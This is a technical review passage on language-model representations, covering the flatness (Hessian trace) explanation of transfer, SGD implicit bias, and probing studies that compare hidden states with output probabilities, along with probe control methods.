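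They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. Adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of a network at a minimum raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace. With σ = 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.0004 if the trace is 8 and by about 0.001 if it is 19.

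### Noise that persists at the minimum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, multiplies it by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. If a classifier fits every training example perfectly, the gradient is zero on every batch and the updates stop. A language model's updates continue even at the minimum, because the missing word remains uncertain.

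For example, suppose "worm" has a true probability of 80%, "bus" has 20%, and the model predicts exactly that. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds of "worm" is −0.2 when the word is "worm" and 0.8 when it is "bus". Weighted by probability, these average to zero, but each example still moves the parameters. The variance of the derivative is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

The second derivative of the loss at this point is also 0.16. The two numbers agree because of the Bartlett identity: if a model's predictions are exact, the covariance matrix of its gradient noise equals the Hessian. To prove it, differentiate −log p twice:

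−∇² log p = (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ − ∇²p / p.

The true probabilities of the words equal p, so averaging with them cancels the division by p in the last term and leaves the second derivative of Σp, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The other term averages to the covariance of the noise, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

A network with two parameters, a and b, shows how such noise causes drift. Its only feature is a in half of all contexts and −a in the other half, and it multiplies this feature by b to get the log-odds of "worm". If "worm" has a probability of 80% in the first half and 20% in the second, every pair with ab = log 4 ≈ 1.39 gives exactly these probabilities. The trace at such a pair is 0.16(a² + b²), which is 2.58 for a = 4 and b = 0.35, but only 0.44 for a = b = 1.18.

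Let g be the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the product ab, and η the learning rate. An update changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga, so

a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²).

With a small learning rate, every update with a positive or negative g shrinks the imbalance between a and b. Meanwhile, the average gradient keeps ab close to 1.39, so the parameters drift along the curve of perfect solutions towards a = b, where the trace is smallest.

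### What the flatness theorem proves

Theorem 3.3 extends this to large networks. Let Γ be the set of all parameter settings with the lowest possible loss, and suppose SGD starts at a point on Γ. As the learning rate η goes to zero, the distribution of its position after K/η² steps converges to the point that the following path reaches at time K:

dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr H(θ).

Here θ is the parameter vector, H is the Hessian, and ∇_Γ is the component of the gradient along Γ. The path stays at the minimal loss and moves towards smaller traces. For the two-parameter network, the equation gives a decay rate of 0.16 for a² − b², which matches the direct calculation. With batches of B examples, the noise covariance is B times smaller and the factor ¼ becomes 1/(4B).

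The theorem assumes that the network can represent p* exactly and that the loss is a very smooth function of the parameters. It also assumes that the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has the same rank everywhere, and that every step uses fresh text. Even then, the path may end at a merely local minimum of the trace, so the theorem does not show that training finds the flattest solution. It also applies only to plain SGD. Liu and colleagues trained most of their models with AdamW and list the lack of a similar theory for Adam as a limitation.

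The predicted drift is also very slow. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 4,096, the two-parameter network would need about 18 billion steps to halve the imbalance. Liu and colleagues trained a 235M transformer on the grammar text by SGD with that learning rate for about 95,000 steps. Its trace fell steeply from 22.8 to 9.95 and then gradually to 7.84. Suppose the drift caused the gradual fall of 2.1. If they used their usual batch size of 4,096 and no momentum, the theorem's equation implies that the model moved a total distance of at most 0.004 across all 235 million parameters during that fall. Such a small movement seems unlikely to reduce the trace by a fifth, so this rough estimate suggests that something else caused much of the fall. Ordinary learning is one candidate, since the loss had not quite reached its minimum.

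*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) describes, without relying on noise, which minimiser gradient descent selects. It covers models with fixed features, in which training adjusts only the word vectors. Among the words that can occur in a context, the differences between logits converge to the true log-odds. If some words can never occur, the word vectors also grow without limit, in a direction that maximises a margin between possible and impossible words. Because the features are fixed, this result cannot explain why trained features are good.

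### Flatness and accuracy in trained networks

By the Bartlett identity, the trace equals the average squared length of the gradient of log p. Liu and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 masked sentences, sampling 50 words per sentence from the model's predictions. This estimate is exact only if those predictions equal p*, so it may differ from the true trace for real text.

| Model | Trace | Task | Accuracy (%) |
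|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 235M, normal training | 8.01 | Task C | 55.7 |
| Grammar, 235M, adversarial training | 19.34 | Task C | 50.2 |
| Grammar, 9M | 19.8 | Task B | 40.4 |
| Grammar, 950M | 12.6 | Task B | 50.5 |
| BookCorpus, dropout and weight decay | 24.55 | RTE | 62.9 |
| BookCorpus, neither | 34.91 | RTE | 60.2 |
| BookCorpus, neither, but with sharpness-aware minimisation | 22.15 | RTE | 62.5 |

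The grammar rows give linear-probe accuracy, and the BookCorpus rows give accuracy after fine-tuning. RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another. Within each group, the network with the largest trace has the lowest accuracy.

Traces of networks with different numbers of parameters are not directly comparable, so Liu and colleagues treated each smaller transformer as a special case of a larger one. They widened it by duplicating and rescaling its weights, and deepened it by adding layers whose weights are zero. The enlarged network makes the same predictions, and the trace with respect to most parameters stays the same. Measured this way, the trace fell with size, from 19.8 at 9 million parameters to 15.2 at 24 million, 13.1 at 210 million and 12.6 at 950 million. On the OPT text it fell from 79.7 at 18 million to 7.1 at 950 million.

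This also suggests why size might help. A large architecture contains every smaller one as a special case, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat as theirs. But training may not find that minimum. Size may also improve features for reasons unrelated to flatness, for example because a deeper network can compute more of the grammar's structure.

Traces also fell during training. The trace of the LSTM trained by SGD on the HMM text fell from 3.84 to 1.31 while its probe's accuracy rose. Between 400,000 and 1.4 million steps, the transformer trained on OpenWebText gained 1.25 points on SST-2 and its trace fell by 5%, from 14.36 to 13.69. But anything that changes steadily during training would also correlate with accuracy.

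The BookCorpus experiment comes closer to a causal test, because sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) targets flatness directly. At each step, SAM approximates the small parameter change that would raise the loss most, then updates the original parameters with the gradient computed at that changed point. Adding SAM to the model without dropout or weight decay reduced its trace by more than a third. It also recovered all of the lost accuracy on QNLI, most of it on RTE and about half of it on SST-2, where the score rose to 90.1%. Pre-training loss was slightly worse with SAM, at 1.89 compared with 1.85, so the result favours flatness over loss as the explanation.

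These results are suggestive but small. RTE's standard validation set has only 277 sentence pairs, so 2.7 points amount to seven or eight pairs. The QNLI result is more reliable because that set is about twenty times larger. Removing dropout and weight decay also increased overfitting, widening the gap between training and validation loss to 0.13. SAM may have helped by reducing overfitting, and flatness may have been a side effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) confirms on newer models that regularisation can affect downstream performance apart from its effect on the loss. Models that differed only in weight decay sometimes had similar pre-training losses but different downstream performance, and the weight decay with the lowest loss was not always the best downstream.

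### A language in which the flattest network transfers

For one artificial language, Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution has useful features. Each sentence consists of an even number T of brackets, half of them left and half right, in any order. The network receives a sentence with one bracket masked and must output 1 if the missing bracket is left and −1 if it is right. In "(()_()", for example, three left brackets and two right brackets are visible, so the missing bracket is right. The correct output always equals the number of visible right brackets minus the number of visible left brackets. The downstream task is to compute the same difference for random bracket strings with nothing masked.

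The network has one attention layer, which takes a weighted average of the brackets' encodings, followed by a layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of that average's coordinates and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The final output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Each position in the sentence has its own input coordinate, so a neuron can weight the third bracket differently from the fifth.

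Two neurons are enough to solve the pre-training task by counting. One is active when right brackets outnumber left ones, the other when left outnumber right, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. Another solution uses a huge number of neurons with random weights, whose output weights are then set to give the right answers. This can work because there are finitely many possible masked sentences (120 for T = 6, ignoring a random sign in the encoding of the mask). The number of neurons the proof requires for this memorising solution grows slightly faster than 2ᵀ.

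The memorising solution has a larger trace because its neurons partly cancel each other. When the loss is zero, the trace is proportional to the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. Let h be the vector from the attention layer, and consider an active neuron with output r and output weight u. Its contribution to the squared length is proportional to

r² + u²‖h‖² ≥ 2‖h‖ · |ur|.

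The trace therefore has a lower limit proportional to the sum of |ur| over the active neurons, while the network's output depends on the signed sum of ur. If one neuron contributes 1, both sums are 1. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2, the output is the same but the sum of absolute values is 5, so the lower limit on the trace is five times as high. Random neurons each respond to many sentences and have output weights of both signs, so much of their contribution cancels. In the counting solution, only one neuron is active at a time, so nothing cancels.

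Theorem 5.1 applies when T is at least 6 and there are at least two neurons. In its proof, Liu and colleagues show that in any solution with the smallest possible trace, every neuron in use gives all visible brackets equal weight and therefore counts them. If one freezes these neurons and fits new output weights to n labelled strings, the network solves the downstream task perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The labelled strings need only include one with more left brackets and one with more right brackets.

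That probability is slightly too high, because the proof treats every difference as 1 or −1. The difference can be zero in a complete string of even length, and such a string provides no information about the output weights. For T = 6 this happens 31% of the time, so ten labelled strings suffice with a probability of about 97% rather than 99.9%. The rest of the argument still works, since a counting neuron's output is proportional to the difference.

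The theorem guarantees transfer only for the flattest solution. It does not prove that the memorising solution fails, although random features would presumably need many more labelled strings. Combining it with Theorem 3.3 also does not fully explain the advantage, because nobody has proved both the drift towards flatter solutions and its benefit for the same language. In the bracket language, the visible brackets always determine the missing one, so the loss can reach zero. The gradient noise then vanishes, and the drift stops.

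In their preprint, Liu and colleagues expect that a more general proof of the link between flatness and transfer would need new theoretical tools. Existing proofs for supervised learning use flatness to bound the gap between performance on training data and on new data, but this gap is usually tiny in language-model pre-training.

### Rescaling changes flatness without changing what a probe can do

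Dinh and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) that one can make a network sharper without changing what it computes. Suppose a neuron in the bracket network has an output of 1, an output weight of 1 and an input vector h of length 1. It adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the squared gradient. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the neuron now adds 100 + 0.01. Its contribution to the trace has grown fiftyfold, yet a linear probe on its output can make exactly the same predictions as before with a weight one-tenth as large.

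Liu and colleagues reply that such networks are artificial. If the layers have balanced weights at the start, training tends to keep them balanced, so natural networks are unlikely to differ in this way. This is a reasonable defence of comparing checkpoints from one training run. It is weaker for the adversarial network, because that network was trained on a different objective and nobody has checked how much of its larger trace comes from rescaling.

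In the two-parameter network, the drift reduces the trace from 2.58 to 0.44, but only by making a smaller and b larger. A linear probe can distinguish contexts with feature a from those with feature −a equally well before and after. So SGD can make a network much flatter without improving its features, even where the theorem applies exactly. Flatness could explain better probes only if the drift changed which information a linear probe can extract from the features, as the bracket theorem suggests it might.

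### Later tests of flatness

Flatness has an obvious benefit if somebody changes the parameters after pre-training. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for a change Δ to the parameters of a trained model:

rise in pre-training loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ.

A model forgets less when the loss is flatter in the direction of Δ. Watts and colleagues trained next-word models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM and with AdamW, then fine-tuned them on five datasets of code, mathematics, instructions and music. At equal pre-training loss, the SAM models forgot less. In a larger test, they continued training a model of about a billion parameters with each method. Compared with AdamW, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and reduced the damage from compressing the parameters to 4 bits by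 40%.

A linear probe, however, does not change the model's parameters, so this mechanism cannot explain the probe's accuracy. The larger test also gives no sign that the flatter model was better before it was changed. Its average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary model. Benchmarks score the model's outputs, so a probe on its features might have given a different result, but Watts and colleagues did not run one.

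The learning rate can also affect flatness. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared this practice with keeping the rate constant after warm-up. Their 1-billion-parameter models had traces two to three times larger when the rate decayed. Before fine-tuning, the constant-rate models scored 1.7 points below the best alternative at 1 billion parameters and 0.8 points below it at 8 billion. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above the best alternative.

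Across the 1-billion-parameter models, the correlation between the trace and the score after fine-tuning was −0.709. Yano and colleagues list seven such models, and with so few, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The constant-rate models also had higher pre-training losses, by 0.071 and 0.127, so the models were not compared at equal loss. As with SAM, the advantage appeared only after fine-tuning, which fits the idea that flatness protects a model while its parameters change.

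Other measurements cast doubt on whether longer training generally makes language models flatter. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) followed a next-word model trained by AdamW at a constant learning rate. The model's sharpness, adjusted for how AdamW scales its steps, rose to the level at which training becomes unstable and then fluctuated around it. Watts and colleagues also found that models pre-trained on more text were sharper in the direction of fine-tuning. By contrast, *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that models move from sharper to flatter regions early in training. It also finds that models trained with smaller batches are in flatter regions, as expected if gradient noise causes flattening.

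These findings do not contradict Theorem 3.3, because it applies to SGD at the minimal loss and these models were still far from it. The studies also measure curvature differently, and the trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions, can fall while the curvature in the most sharply curved direction rises. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that the falling traces in the grammar experiments are typical of language models.

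*Nexus* offers a different explanation for gains at equal loss. When a model's parameters are close to the best ones for a new task, its loss on that task exceeds the minimum by about half the squared distance to those best parameters, multiplied by the curvature in that direction. Flat solutions reduce this excess through lower curvature, while the Nexus optimiser aims to reduce the distance. It takes small steps on several batches in turn and passes the total displacement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. This favours parameters at which the gradients from different sources of text point in similar directions.

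At 1 billion parameters, models trained with and without this method had the same pre-training loss, 1.826, but average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 23.6% with the method and 21.9% without it. At 3 billion parameters, the losses were 1.602 with the method and 1.606 without it, and the average accuracies were 40.3% and 37.1%. Much of the larger model's gain came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, on which accuracy rose from 44% to 59%.

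This is good evidence that the training algorithm can matter at nearly equal loss. The evidence that distance is the reason is weaker, because the distance to the best parameters for GSM8K fell by only 3%, and the similarity between the gradients for GSM8K and for the pre-training text fell slightly. The choice of optimiser does not always matter. *Nexus* compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser, and found almost the same downstream loss at any given pre-training loss. All of these scores depend on the models' outputs, so they do not show whether any of the methods would improve a linear probe.

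### No trace for the look-up table

None of these studies measures the flatness of the look-up table, whose features are p* itself. Liu and colleagues report no trace for it. The trace depends on the parameters, so measuring it would require choosing a specific implementation of the table.

Traces are comparable only within the same architecture, so a fair test would need a transformer of the same shape whose features equal p*. The table's trace would depend heavily on how the table was implemented. If it had a separate adjustable logit for every word in every context, its trace would be the average over contexts of 1 − Σp*², which is always below 1. The table would then be far flatter than the normally trained transformer, whose trace is 8.01, even though a linear probe on p* did worse. Because the architectures differ, this is not a fair counterexample to the flatness explanation.

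The adversarial network is the closest available comparison. Even if its larger trace fully explained why its features are worse than the normal network's, most of the normal features' lead over p* on Task A would remain unexplained. For flatness to explain the rest, a transformer that implements the table would have to be even sharper than the adversarial network, and nobody has built one to test this.

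## Do hidden states hold information that output probabilities lack?

Nobody knows p* for a natural language, so studies of real language models compare hidden states with the model's own output probabilities. Hidden states are the vectors that a network computes at each layer, and the features f are those of the last layer. The softmax layer computes the probabilities from f, and the question is how much information this step discards or makes impossible to recover with a linear probe.

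Such studies are only indirect evidence about p*. If hidden states do better than a model's probabilities, those probabilities may be poor estimates of p*, and p* itself might have done as well as the hidden states. Most of the studies also reduce the output to a single number, such as the probability of a sentence, whereas Saunshi and colleagues gave their GPT-2 classifiers whole vectors computed from the probabilities.

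### Grammatical sentences and probable sentences

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common grammatical mistake, but it is almost certainly more likely to occur than a correct sentence with an unusual meaning, such as one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. A model that predicted text perfectly would therefore give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models' hidden states still separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

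They took 50,000 sentences from news text and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the originals from the damaged copies using only the hidden state at the last token. They chose the layer using held-out sentences of the same kind, so the test sets played no part in training. For comparison, they scored each sentence by its average log-probability per token, which needs no training.

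The probe scored higher than probability on all three English test sets with all six models, which ranged from 1 to 9 billion parameters. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs that differ only slightly, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA and SyntaxGym contain single sentences. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for Llama-3.1-8B and for OLMo-3-7B, where the probe's leads were smallest.

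| Test | Llama, probability | Llama, probe | OLMo, probability | OLMo, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

On BLiMP, the probe's lead is much larger in AUC than in accuracy on pairs. The two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so most influences on probability other than the error cancel out. AUC also compares unrelated sentences, where a rare name can lower a sentence's probability more than a grammatical mistake does.

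The probe was trained only on English, but it matched or beat probability on most tests in six other languages. On Russian sentences, the probabilities of four models did worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.44 to 0.47, while the probe's AUCs were 0.58 to 0.65.

Probability did better than the probe at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Both sentences are grammatical, so the result suggests that the probe responds mainly to grammar. But the probe also did worse on some tests of grammar. With Llama-3.1-8B, it picked the correct sentence in 77% of Dutch pairs, compared with 84% for probability, and in 78% of English pairs that test ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words, compared with 86%. Probability was more accurate on both kinds of pair with every model tested.

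Wang and colleagues also gave the probe the sentence's log-probability as an extra input, but this did not consistently improve the results. A linear regression on the last token's hidden state explained 51% to 68% of the variation in log-probability, so the probe already had access to much of that information.

This is good evidence that a sentence's probability is a poor measure of its grammaticality. It is weaker evidence that the full output lacks the information, because the comparison was between a single untrained score and probes that had thousands of inputs and labelled examples. Probes restricted to about ten hidden-state entries still worked well on BLiMP, so the number of inputs doesn't fully explain the probes' advantage, but those entries were chosen using labelled examples. A fairer comparison would use a probe trained on all the next-token log-probabilities at the last position.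 If the word vectors meet the rank condition, that probe could match any linear probe on f. It might still do worse than the probes that Wang and colleagues used, because those worked best on layers between about a third and two-thirds of the way through the network.

### Correct answers with low probability

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for facts. To measure a model's knowledge of a fact, it collects correct and incorrect answers to a question, pairs each correct answer with each incorrect one, and computes the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. External scoring methods can use only the model's token probabilities, while internal ones can use its hidden states. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average share than every external method.

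For example, they asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", so there were eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking by probability put the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and ranking by the probability of a positive reply, did so in five. A linear probe on the hidden states did so in all eight.

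The full experiment tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it was not among them. The probe scored higher than all three external methods for every model and every type of question. Its average relative lead over the best external method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1% and none of the 1,000 samples was correct.

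The practical gain was smaller. The models' default answers had an average accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When the experimenters added the correct answer to every set of samples that lacked it, choosing by probe score reached 32.0%.

The definition requires an internal method to beat every possible external one, and three external methods are a small sample. The probe also learned from 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the external methods had no training. A classifier trained on the output probabilities with the same labels would also count as external. Its score would show how much of the 40% comes from the hidden states and how much from the training.

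### When the output already contains the answer

More recent experiments found a much smaller gap. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even on argument types absent from the probe's training data.

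The model's output nevertheless contained most of this information. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes". The difference was positive for every problem, so the model always answered "yes", but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Used as a score for validity, the difference had an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other problems raised the accuracy from 50% to 81%.

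| Model | Logit difference (AUC) | Probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The logit difference is f · (φ("yes") − φ("no")), so it is a linear rule on the features, with weights from the output layer. In the larger models, a probe fitted to labelled examples hardly improved on it. The probe had a larger advantage on another task, in which the smallest model had to track an ant's position on a grid. With two or three moves, the AUC was 0.704 for the probe and 0.587 for the logit difference. With four to six moves, neither did much better than guessing.

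A misplaced cut-off may also explain part of an earlier result. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that linear probes consistently chose the right option more often than the models did. That comparison uses the models' chosen answers, so a bias towards one option would lower their accuracy even if their probabilities contained useful information.

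A constant shift in the scores cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compare answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The two studies therefore disagree about how much information the output probabilities lose, possibly because one tests recall of obscure facts and the other tests logic with all the premises in the prompt.

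Villuri and colleagues raise a further doubt about studies in which models write their own answers. When their models wrote conclusions instead of judging them, ten simple measurements of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than hidden states did. For the 4B model under strict grading, the text measurements reached an AUC of 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without a probe. Villuri and colleagues did not run this check on the questions of Gekhman and colleagues, whose answers are short names and offer fewer such clues.

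### Why a hidden state should contain more than the next word

In a next-word transformer, each position attends to the hidden states of all earlier positions. A hidden state therefore affects every later prediction as well as its own, so it may need to contain information that is irrelevant to the next word.

Suppose a text consists of groups of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. When the second bit is 1, the third is 1 if the first was 0 and 0 if the first was 1. A model that discarded the first bit would predict the second equally well, but could do no better than chance on the third.

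Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on this process and on another called Mess3. Both are hidden Markov models, so one can calculate the exact probability of each of the process's hidden states given the text so far. They call this list of probabilities the belief state. For next-word prediction, it is the counterpart of the posterior q in the proofs of Wei and colleagues. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to test whether a linear map could recover the belief state from the transformers' hidden states.

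For Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, linear regression could recover the belief states from the last layer alone. These states form an intricate fractal, which the regression reproduced closely.

The three-bit process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues concatenated the vectors from all layers. The distances between the recovered belief states closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but not those between the next-token distributions (R² = 0.31). The transformer's layers together therefore preserved distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token.

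The last layer can lose these distinctions because its output goes only to the output layer, so it needs to contain only the information that determines the next-token distribution. By contrast, attention at later positions uses the hidden states that enter each layer.

### From belief states to a better probe

Belief states offer a direct explanation of how hidden states could beat p*. As *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) sets out, a fixed matrix M turns the belief state into the next-token distribution, so p* = Mq. Suppose that a linear map also recovers q from a hidden state h, so that q = Ah + b. Then for any weights v,

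v · p* = v · M(Ah + b).

The right side is a linear function of h plus a constant, so every linear probe on p* is also a linear probe on h, and L(h) ≤ L(p*). The inequality is strict for some tasks whose labels distinguish belief states with the same p*, such as recognising the harbour in the language of "hen" and "boat".

For Mess3, this applies approximately to the last layer. Its vectors have 64 entries, but with three tokens at most two directions can affect the predictions, so the rest could hold other information. The softmax layer makes the centred log-probabilities linear in the features, and the regression suggests that the probabilities are nearly linear in them too. A probe on these features could therefore use either the probabilities or the centred log-probabilities, depending on which suits its task.

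A transformer does not have to store belief states linearly in its hidden states. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network must keep all information relevant to the future to predict optimally, because its current state is its only memory. A transformer can instead recompute what it needs from earlier positions. The paper also mentions a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly, even though its belief states are not linear in its hidden states. Perfect prediction therefore does not require the linear form, which training happened to produce.

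It is also unclear how much training shapes hidden states to help predictions at later positions. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tested this by blocking part of the training signal, so that errors at one position could not adjust the hidden states at earlier ones. The results suggest that small models like GPT-2 compute little specifically for later tokens, and that the information that helps with the current prediction mostly also helps with later ones. Computation specifically for later tokens seemed to matter more in larger models.

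Shai and colleagues used processes with at most five hidden states and three tokens. They expect a real language to have more hidden states than a network has dimensions, so the network would have to compress any representation of beliefs. Two later studies tried more realistic settings. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* found linearly readable belief states in large pre-trained models prompted with an HMM's output. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) planted a hidden variable with eight values in natural-looking text, and a linear map could read the belief about it from a model trained on that text. Neither result shows that models form such beliefs about the hidden variables of ordinary English.

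### Middle layers and last layers

If the last layer specialises in the next word, earlier layers should often be better for other tasks. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on the model. *Future Lens* (2023) used linear models to predict tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state. According to Shai and colleagues, accuracy for distant tokens also peaked in the intermediate layers.

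Probes on the earliest layers can do badly too. In the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, a probe for logical validity had an AUC of at most 0.60 through layer 4 and about 0.95 from layer 16 onwards. The early layers had the same premises and conclusion, but the network had not yet computed how they were related. Middle layers can do well because they come after much of this computation and before the network converts the result into a prediction.

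Skean and colleagues attribute the strong peak in the middle layers to next-token training. BERT's hidden states changed less from layer to layer than those of Pythia, a next-token model. The contrast was clearer in image models, where probes on two models trained to fill in hidden patches kept improving up to the last layer, while probes on a model trained to predict the next patch did best in the middle layers.

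### Does the argument apply to masked models?

In a masked model, every position can attend to every other at each layer, so hidden states don't need to carry information forward for later words. But the hidden state of a visible word still helps predict the gaps elsewhere in the text. If the third bit of a group is missing, for example, the network has to combine the first two to predict it. The gaps change from one training example to the next, which favours hidden states that are useful for many predictions. However, the input marks where the gaps are, so the network could compute only what those gaps require.

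The argument therefore carries over in a weaker form, and only to the layers below the last. At a gap, the last layer needs to supply only p*. At a visible word where the model is not trained to make a prediction, nothing uses the last layer's vector. If the probe of Liu and colleagues did better because of information of this kind in the last layer, that information was carried up from lower layers even though the last layer did not need it. The results for BERT and for masked image models make this plausible, because they suggest that masked training discards less information from lower to higher layers. Probing each layer of the grammar-trained transformer would test this explanation.

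Zhao and colleagues probed masked models and could partly recover the probability that a stretch of words forms a unit. This result fits the argument because that probability is useful for predicting many different masked words.

### What the probe learns by itself

A successful supervised probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. For example, if a hidden state identifies the word at its position, a probe can memorise which words are usually nouns, even if the network never computed parts of speech.

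In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Pre-training cannot have encoded the labels, so the probe's accuracy on them measures how much it can memorise. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' test with three random labels is also a control task.

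Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but object to control tasks. A control task gives a word the same label every time it appears, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, whereas in real use a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Their alternative, the control function, keeps the real labels and changes the vector instead. One can replace a word's hidden state with a vector that depends only on the word, then compare the two to measure how much information about the label the context added.

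More recent controls target the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and a second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.26 on a Qwen model with 7 billion.

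Shai and colleagues similarly reassigned the belief states to the wrong texts, and the regression then showed no structure. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model had answered correctly, because a probe may learn to detect difficult questions if the wrong answers come mainly from questions that the model cannot answer. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model, since a probe may learn to detect improbable text if the wrong answers are ones that the model would never produce.

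Removing part of the input can also show that a probe relies on a shortcut. Villuri and colleagues deleted the premises from their logic problems, which makes it impossible to judge whether a conclusion follows. The probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its success came from the wording or plausibility of the conclusions. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but with the roles swapped, the AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.592.

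These precautions matter most when only one side of a comparison has a trained probe, as in the work on grammaticality and on hidden knowledge. Liu and colleagues instead trained linear probes on both the features and p*, using the same labels. A control task could still reveal a difference between the two. Suppose each sentence were given a random label that depended only on which words occurred in it. If a probe on the features learned these labels much better than a probe on p* did, the visible words would be easier to recover from the features.
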